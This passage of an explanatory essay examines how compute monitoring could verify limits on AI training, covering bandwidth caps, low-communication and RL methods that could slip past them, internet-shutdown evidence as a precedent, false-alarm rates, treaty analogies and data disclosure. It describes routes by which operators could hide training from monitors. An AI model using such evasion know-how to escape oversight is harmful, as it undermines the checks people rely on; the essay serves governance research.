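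Lucid Computing estimates that this would make such a run at least 350 times slower. An AI model wrote the analysis behind that figure, and the company has not yet built or tested the system. The estimate also assumes that inspectors decide which pods share a router. If the operator decided, the run could be as little as 25 times slower. The estimate doesn't cover models small enough to train inside one pod.

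### Can training get by with less communication?

Researchers have developed training methods that send much less data. In one called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it with 500 steps between exchanges, the total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

Their monitor still caught the run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. Spreading the bursts out wouldn't have kept the traffic under the proposed limit. The ordinary run would have taken about an hour and a half to send its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second. If the DiLoCo run took as long, its traffic averaged about 20 megabytes a second, 20 times the limit.

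Newer methods also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Participants exchanged results only every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, each in a shortened form, which made the updates 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, which was trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as much text.

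An update containing one in 64 of the 72 billion changes, at 14 bits each, is about 2 gigabytes. Sending it under a cap of 1 megabyte a second would take 33 minutes, so the cap would slow such a run but might not stop it.

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave exchanges large and regular enough to notice. They expect their method to fail only if the separate parts of a run hardly need to communicate. They were confident partly because the low-communication experiments they knew of involved models of at most a billion parameters, but *Covenant-72B* has since weakened that argument.

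Regular exchanges can also be far apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that an earlier model, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The paper describes detection by data volume and internet addresses as possible, but difficult unless cloud companies share information.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a harder case, in which a developer spreads a training run over many small, unregistered sites with ordinary internet connections. The simulation suggests that such a run could exceed existing legal thresholds, though it would cost much more than a run in a single data center. Rahman thinks traffic monitoring would probably fail, because each site's encrypted traffic could look like an ordinary customer's.

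These conclusions conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different assumptions. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies run all the large jobs, know their customers and report to a regulator. In Rahman's scenario, the developer owns the chips and nobody has installed a tap or a cap. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters, and rewarding whistleblowers.

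The simulation is uncertain at large scales because the largest real run it draws on, *Covenant-72B*, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for caps. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning after initial training. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again.

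Most of the work in reinforcement learning for reasoning models is ordinary inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating the model's attempts at answers took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49% to 58% because the answers were shorter.

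The chips that generate attempts don't have to exchange corrections with each other. They send out text and regularly receive the updated model. A cap therefore slows reinforcement learning mainly by delaying these updates, and developers have found ways to shrink them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a system that sends only the numbers that have changed, without losing any information. For a model with 671 billion parameters, it projects that an update would shrink from 1,342 gigabytes to about 31. At the two caps discussed above, the transfer would take:

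| | 1 megabyte a second | 125 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 16 days | 3 hours |
| Only the changes | 9 hours | 4 minutes |

Lucid Computing's cap would therefore barely slow these updates, but the stricter cap could still delay them considerably. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to improve such methods. For example, *AReaL-DTE* (2026) tests sending compressed updates between a training cluster and a separate cluster that generates attempts.

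The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that a developer could use declared chips to generate attempts and a much smaller hidden site to update the model. It concludes that bandwidth caps and today's prototypes for rechecking answers would probably not slow reinforcement learning much. It proposes three stronger checks, any one of which would probably be enough against current methods:

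- The verifier reruns samples of the declared work and measures how much computing or memory it needs. The declared work has to account for more than 95% of the site's capacity.
- The chips erase their memory every few minutes and reload only the approved model. Under a strict cap, a hidden model would disappear before it had finished loading.
- Rechecking becomes so exact that an operator could hide data in less than 0.01% of the answers' traffic. Current prototypes leave about 1%.

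Power evidence might come close to supporting the first check. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, up to 5.9% of a chip's capacity could still go to hidden work, just over the 5% this check allows.

When the essay first appeared, nobody had demonstrated any of the three at the required level. Its author later added that some prototypes would probably be ready within months. If the prototypes work, the author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that get around them, if such methods exist. AI systems that did the research could shorten that time.

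## How should an alarm become a finding that a rule was broken?

In November 2023 and November 2024, many Kenyans lost access to the messaging app Telegram during the national school exams. Volunteers running OONI's app recorded the failed connections, and in May 2025 their measurements became evidence in a case before Kenya's High Court. A verifier of AI compute would need a similar process for turning measurements into evidence. A regular pattern in power use or a burst of network traffic can raise an alarm, but someone still has to establish what happened, who was responsible and whether it broke a rule.

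### What the measurements showed in Kenya

OONI wrote its analysis as an expert opinion for the court. The analysts compared the failed connections with the exam timetable, left out networks with too few tests or inconsistent failures, and published their code. They also listed the limits of the data. For instance, the test of Telegram's app only checks whether a connection opens, so it wrongly reports that the app works if a censor interrupts the connection a moment later.

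For 2024, OONI could compare its results with the regulator's instructions to providers to block Telegram only on weekdays during exam hours. The provider Jambonet blocked the app's servers only in those hours. But on one Safaricom network, Telegram's website stayed blocked outside exam hours and all weekend. Safaricom's customers couldn't use the browser version until November 29, about a week after the exams. OONI's measurements showed where and when the blocking took place, and it knew from the instructions who had asked for it. For 2023, the regulator doesn't appear to have acknowledged any block, so the timing is the main clue to who was behind it.

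Seven organizations filed the case on May 13, 2025. A day later, the judge barred the government and the other respondents from shutting down or throttling the internet until the court decided the case, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Court Orders Communications Authority of Kenya Not To Shut Down Internet*. The Standard newspaper reports that the judge also ordered the government to preserve all information about the alleged earlier shutdown. That order matters because outside measurements can't replace deleted internal records.

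The ruling did not end the blocking. Telegram became inaccessible on at least three Kenyan networks on June 25, 2025, during anti-government protests (Yachmeneva and Xynou, *Kenya blocked Telegram amid anti-government protests*, 2025). But the case encouraged others to use the same kind of evidence. Lawyers in Tanzania asked OONI for data to support their challenge to the blocking of X. In a separate Kenyan case, the High Court struck down a government committee's power to disable websites and apps (ARTICLE 19, *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act*, 2026).

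### Counting observations instead of organizations

M-Lab's *OMG User Guide*, produced jointly with OONI, IODA and Censored Planet, advises analysts to treat an alarm in one dataset as a reason to check the others. The datasets have different weaknesses. Censored Planet can miss filters close to the user, which OONI's volunteers are better placed to detect, and M-Lab's data on connection speeds can arrive a day late. Missing data can also help. OONI received no measurements from Tanzania during the October 2025 shutdown, which fits what IODA and Cloudflare recorded.

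Most individual outages lack confirmation from a second source. In *Stitching the Internet's Blind Spots*, Künzig, Vollhardt and colleagues (2026) merged three sets of outage data for 2024: IODA's, Cloudflare's manually checked list, and data from ANT, the project behind Trinocular. They found that 81% of IODA's outages and 90% of ANT's appeared in no other set, compared with 45% of Cloudflare's.

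An unconfirmed outage can still be real. IODA and Cloudflare both missed Senegal's disruption after a submarine cable off West Africa broke, although other sources confirmed it. Merging the data also corrected the end date of Bangladesh's July 2024 shutdown. The Internet Society had reported that it ended on July 23, but the merged data showed disruptions until July 28–31.

Künzig and colleagues left OONI out of the comparison partly because OONI's researchers use IODA's signals, so its reports would not be independent confirmation. A verifier of AI compute should likewise count separate observations rather than the agencies that endorse an alarm, so three governments relying on the same satellite image would count as one observation.

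An alarm also achieves little if nobody has time to investigate it. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 national shutdowns since 2022 that Access Now had recorded but IODA's team had not. In a few cases, including some in Iran and Sierra Leone, several signals had dropped and IODA had issued alerts, but the team lacked the capacity to document the event.

Other shutdowns were hard to detect. During one shutdown in Sudan, responses to probes fell from 90% to 40% over six days, too gradually for an algorithm that looks for sudden drops. In Senegal, traffic fell to almost nothing at two providers while the national total barely changed. IODA's list included a national shutdown in 18 of the 30 countries where Access Now recorded one in 2021, but in only 7 of 34 in 2024.

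Users sometimes notice blocking before any monitoring system does. Users' posts on forums and software sites first revealed some of China's blocking methods, according to research summarized by Lantern. Censored Planet is building a warning system that looks for sudden increases in Google searches for censorship-evasion tools. In data from 76 countries, it found 149 confirmed censorship events, 62 of them previously unreported, according to OONI's *OMG! Summary of the 3rd Open Measurement Gathering* (2025). For a secret training run, the nearest equivalent to these users would be the engineers and contractors at the site, who are far fewer and risk much more by speaking up.

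### Who pays for the observers?

Bischof and colleagues report that IODA was offline from November 2021 to early February 2022 while its team moved it from San Diego to Georgia Tech. Other projects archive routing data, but nobody can now send the probes that IODA missed. A gap that long could hide almost an entire training run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips.

The move also cost the project money. A US State Department grant that should have run until September 2022 ended in August 2021, according to CAIDA's *Improving IODA's capabilities to monitor Internet connectivity shutdowns*. Network telescopes can also lose the unused addresses they monitor, because those addresses are valuable. In 2019, the foundation that owned most of the San Diego telescope's addresses sold about four million of them to Amazon. Cheek and colleagues found that the telescope signal visibly dropped in 96% of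 documented shutdowns from 2018 to 2021 but only 54% from 2022 to 2024. They haven't yet determined how much of the decline is due to IODA's switch to a smaller telescope and how much to changes in how governments shut down the internet.

Several of these projects share a funder, the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit funded by the US government. It awarded IODA's team $960,840, according to Georgia Tech, and paid for all four gatherings. In March 2025, the fund sued the US Agency for Global Media for terminating its grant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. A year later, a federal judge ruled that the termination was unlawful and that the agency must comply with agreements entitling the fund to $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

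The ruling doesn't remove the dependence on one government. OONI, which received a significant part of its budget from US grants and contracts, warns that the cuts put its work at risk. It has joined a cryptocurrency fundraising campaign that gives more matching money to projects with more individual donors.

An AI verifier with a single main funder would have a worse problem, because the funder might also be one of the states under inspection. The funder could then cut the budget just as the verifier began to investigate it.

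### Who bears the risk of a measurement?

Measuring censorship can put the people whose connections or machines are used at risk. OONI volunteers contact banned sites from their own connections, and their internet providers may be able to see this. Remote tests can shift the risk to machine owners who never agreed to take part. Censored Planet therefore uses only servers that belong to organizations and accepts sparser coverage in some countries.

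The best-known dispute concerns Encore, a system that Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented in 2015. Website owners added code to their pages that made each visitor's browser try to load something from a possibly censored site and report the result. Encore collected data from nearly 90,000 internet addresses in 170 countries, mostly without the visitors' knowledge. A visitor in a repressive country could have appeared to be looking for banned material.

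Burnett and Feamster argued that ordinary web pages already make browsers contact many other sites. They also thought asking visitors for consent could increase the danger, because the visitors could no longer credibly deny knowing about the test. They later limited the tests to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which many pages contacted anyway. Their universities' ethics boards decided the project was not research on human subjects. The conference accepted the paper but printed a statement on it that the program committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments.

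Researchers who scan the internet often let network operators opt out, as Trinocular's developers do. An AI agreement couldn't offer data centers the same choice, because an operator with something to hide would opt out. The operator's consent would instead come through the agreement or national law.

But that consent wouldn't cover everyone affected. A network tap could expose customers' prompts, electricity records could reveal the habits of other people on the grid, and employees who spoke to inspectors could be fired or imprisoned. If nobody told cloud customers about the monitoring, they would be in much the same position as Encore's visitors.

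Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines this problem under US law. A rule drafted in January 2024 would have made cloud companies report certain large training runs by foreign customers, along with the customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, but President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later. Lu considers it constitutional to require objective figures such as the processing power used or the length of a run. She argues that forced access to customers' encrypted data could be an unreasonable search, and that making a company write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. These legal risks are a reason to start with power readings and other totals, and to ask for content only when there is a specific suspicion.

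### From 180 false alarms a year to two

Suppose that a verifier monitors 500 sites with a test that raises a false alarm at 0.1% of them each day, the rate that the running power test was designed to achieve. Over a year this gives

500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 180 false alarms.

If each false alarm took an analyst two weeks to investigate, the verifier would need about eight full-time analysts for false alarms alone. A second check that wrongly confirmed 1% of them would leave about two a year, if its errors were independent of the first check's.

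If a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that also produces a false positive in the second check, that check would wrongly confirm all 18 of them, along with about two of the rest. The table also assumes two hidden runs a year and that each check detects 90% of them.

| Evidence | False alarms a year | Hidden runs detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 180 | 1.8 | 1% |
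| Second check, fully independent | 2 | 1.6 | about 45% |
| Second check, with a tenth of false alarms sharing a cause | 20 | 1.6 | 8% |

A power controller that switches in a steady rhythm would produce the same misleading readings on a second power meter. A record of the site's network traffic or a search for an unreported job would be a better second check, just as IODA's team looks for drops in two different signals.

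The verifier could also look for simultaneous alarms at unrelated sites, which might mean its own meters had received a faulty software update. But it shouldn't dismiss such alarms automatically, because a state that knew they would be dismissed could start several hidden runs at once.

A workable procedure might have five steps:

1. The first alarm stays confidential and obliges the operator to preserve its job records and saved models.
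2. The verifier checks a different kind of evidence.
3. If the suspicion remains, the operator has a fixed time to explain it, for example by pointing to a declared job.
4. If the explanation is missing or doesn't fit the measurements, inspectors visit the site.
5. The inspectors report what they found, and the parties to the agreement decide whether it was a violation.

The duty to preserve records has to come first, because an operator could delete a model long before inspectors arrived. The Kenyan court also imposed this duty at the start of its case.

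Before finding that a rule was broken, inspectors would need to establish that the computation behind the alarm was training, and not another program with the same rhythm. They would then need to estimate its size from job records, saved versions of the model and parts of the calculation repeated on trusted chips. They would also need to find out whether the operator or a customer ran it, and whether an exemption covered it. An operator might refuse them entry or claim to have lost the records, so the agreement should state the consequences of either in advance.

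If inspectors came only after an alarm, every visit would look like an accusation. In the example with shared causes, more than nine in ten of those accusations would be wrong, unless the operators' explanations had already resolved the false alarms. Routine visits at random times would make each inspection less scandalous and might catch something the meters missed.

### What arms-control treaties leave to governments

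Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with satellites. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification," mainly spy satellites, or to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. But neither had to change its existing construction practices, so not everything that was hard to see counted as concealment.

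An AI agreement would need a similar distinction. Banning the batteries that smooth a data center's power would be unreasonable, because operators also install them to protect the grid. The agreement could instead guarantee the verifier a meter between the batteries and the chips. It could also forbid operators from jamming sensors, forging readings or adding disguises whose only purpose is to evade detection.

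The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates measurement from judgment. Its organization in Vienna collects data from stations around the world that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases. All member states can obtain both the raw data and the organization's analysis. Under the treaty, the states, not the organization, judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

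The different kinds of station also provide independent evidence. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, seismic stations detected the explosion immediately. About two weeks later, a station in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which an ordinary explosion would not have released.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection, which needs approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Countries are also asked to report chemical explosions equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, so that others don't mistake them for nuclear tests. A public schedule of large permitted AI training runs would similarly help others avoid mistaking those runs for violations.

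The inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations operate anyway. AI verifiers could likewise collect data before an agreement existed, but they couldn't insist on an inspection without one.

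Leaving the judgment to states also has a drawback, because an ally of the accused could reject good evidence for political reasons and a rival could call weak evidence conclusive. A technical body with the power to declare violations might be more consistent, but powerful states would probably be less willing to let it into their data centers. Shared data at least makes it harder for either side to misrepresent what the instruments recorded.

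### How much of the data should be public?

Open data lets outsiders find mistakes. OONI's critics can rerun its analysis. Kimpson showed that a published classifier mislabeled permitted work, which was possible only because Gargiulo and Kulp had released their recordings. An accused operator would also have good reason to want independent experts to have access to the evidence.

But detailed measurements of a data center can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic fields around the chips, and competitors could tell from even coarse power readings when a company is training. At a military site, an adversary could learn when the computers are busiest and which power lines they depend on. Publishing detectors also helps cheats, as Rahman and Tajdari found when they let people designing disguises study an earlier classifier.

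A compromise would be to publish the methods and error rates but share site data only among the parties. As they record readings, operators could also send hashes of them to the verifier, then hand over the readings themselves only after an alarm. The verifier could then use the hashes to detect any later changes to the data, but not to tell whether the meter was accurate.

For research, an open compute observatory could avoid much of the conflict. Publicly funded computing centers would publish power, temperature and other readings from their chips, with labels showing whether each job was training, inference or something else. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer would be a natural place to start because it has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and was used to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public. Researchers could use measurements from jobs of that size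 to test detectors they have so far tried only in simulations or on single chips. The observatory could later add network taps and off-chip sensors.

Satellite navigation provides a partial precedent. In July 2019, Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week, and the public received little information about the cause. Within about two months, the software developer Bert Hubert and other volunteers set up Galmon, a network of receivers that monitors the satellites independently. They could do this because Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. A chip's readings, by contrast, stay inside the data center unless the operator releases them, and the operator can falsify them.

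The observatory would be voluntary, so it would mostly attract operators that nobody suspects. A company could also publish a few harmless readings and argue that it needed no further checks. The observatory would therefore be more useful for calibrating instruments than for catching violations. For example, it could show how often ordinary inference at a large site produces a rhythm that looks like training.

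Existing international AI initiatives provide mainly for discussion and reporting. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. AI companies voluntarily report on their safety practices under a G7 framework run by the OECD. Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention report on how they carry it out, but the convention does not cover national defense. None of these initiatives gives anyone the right to put a meter in another country's data center or inspect its chips.

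In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that verifying rules on AI development in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to install special-purpose verification hardware and build a data center, checked by all sides, where inspectors could analyze sensitive data without taking it away. Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, because states are unlikely to accept detailed checks on them.
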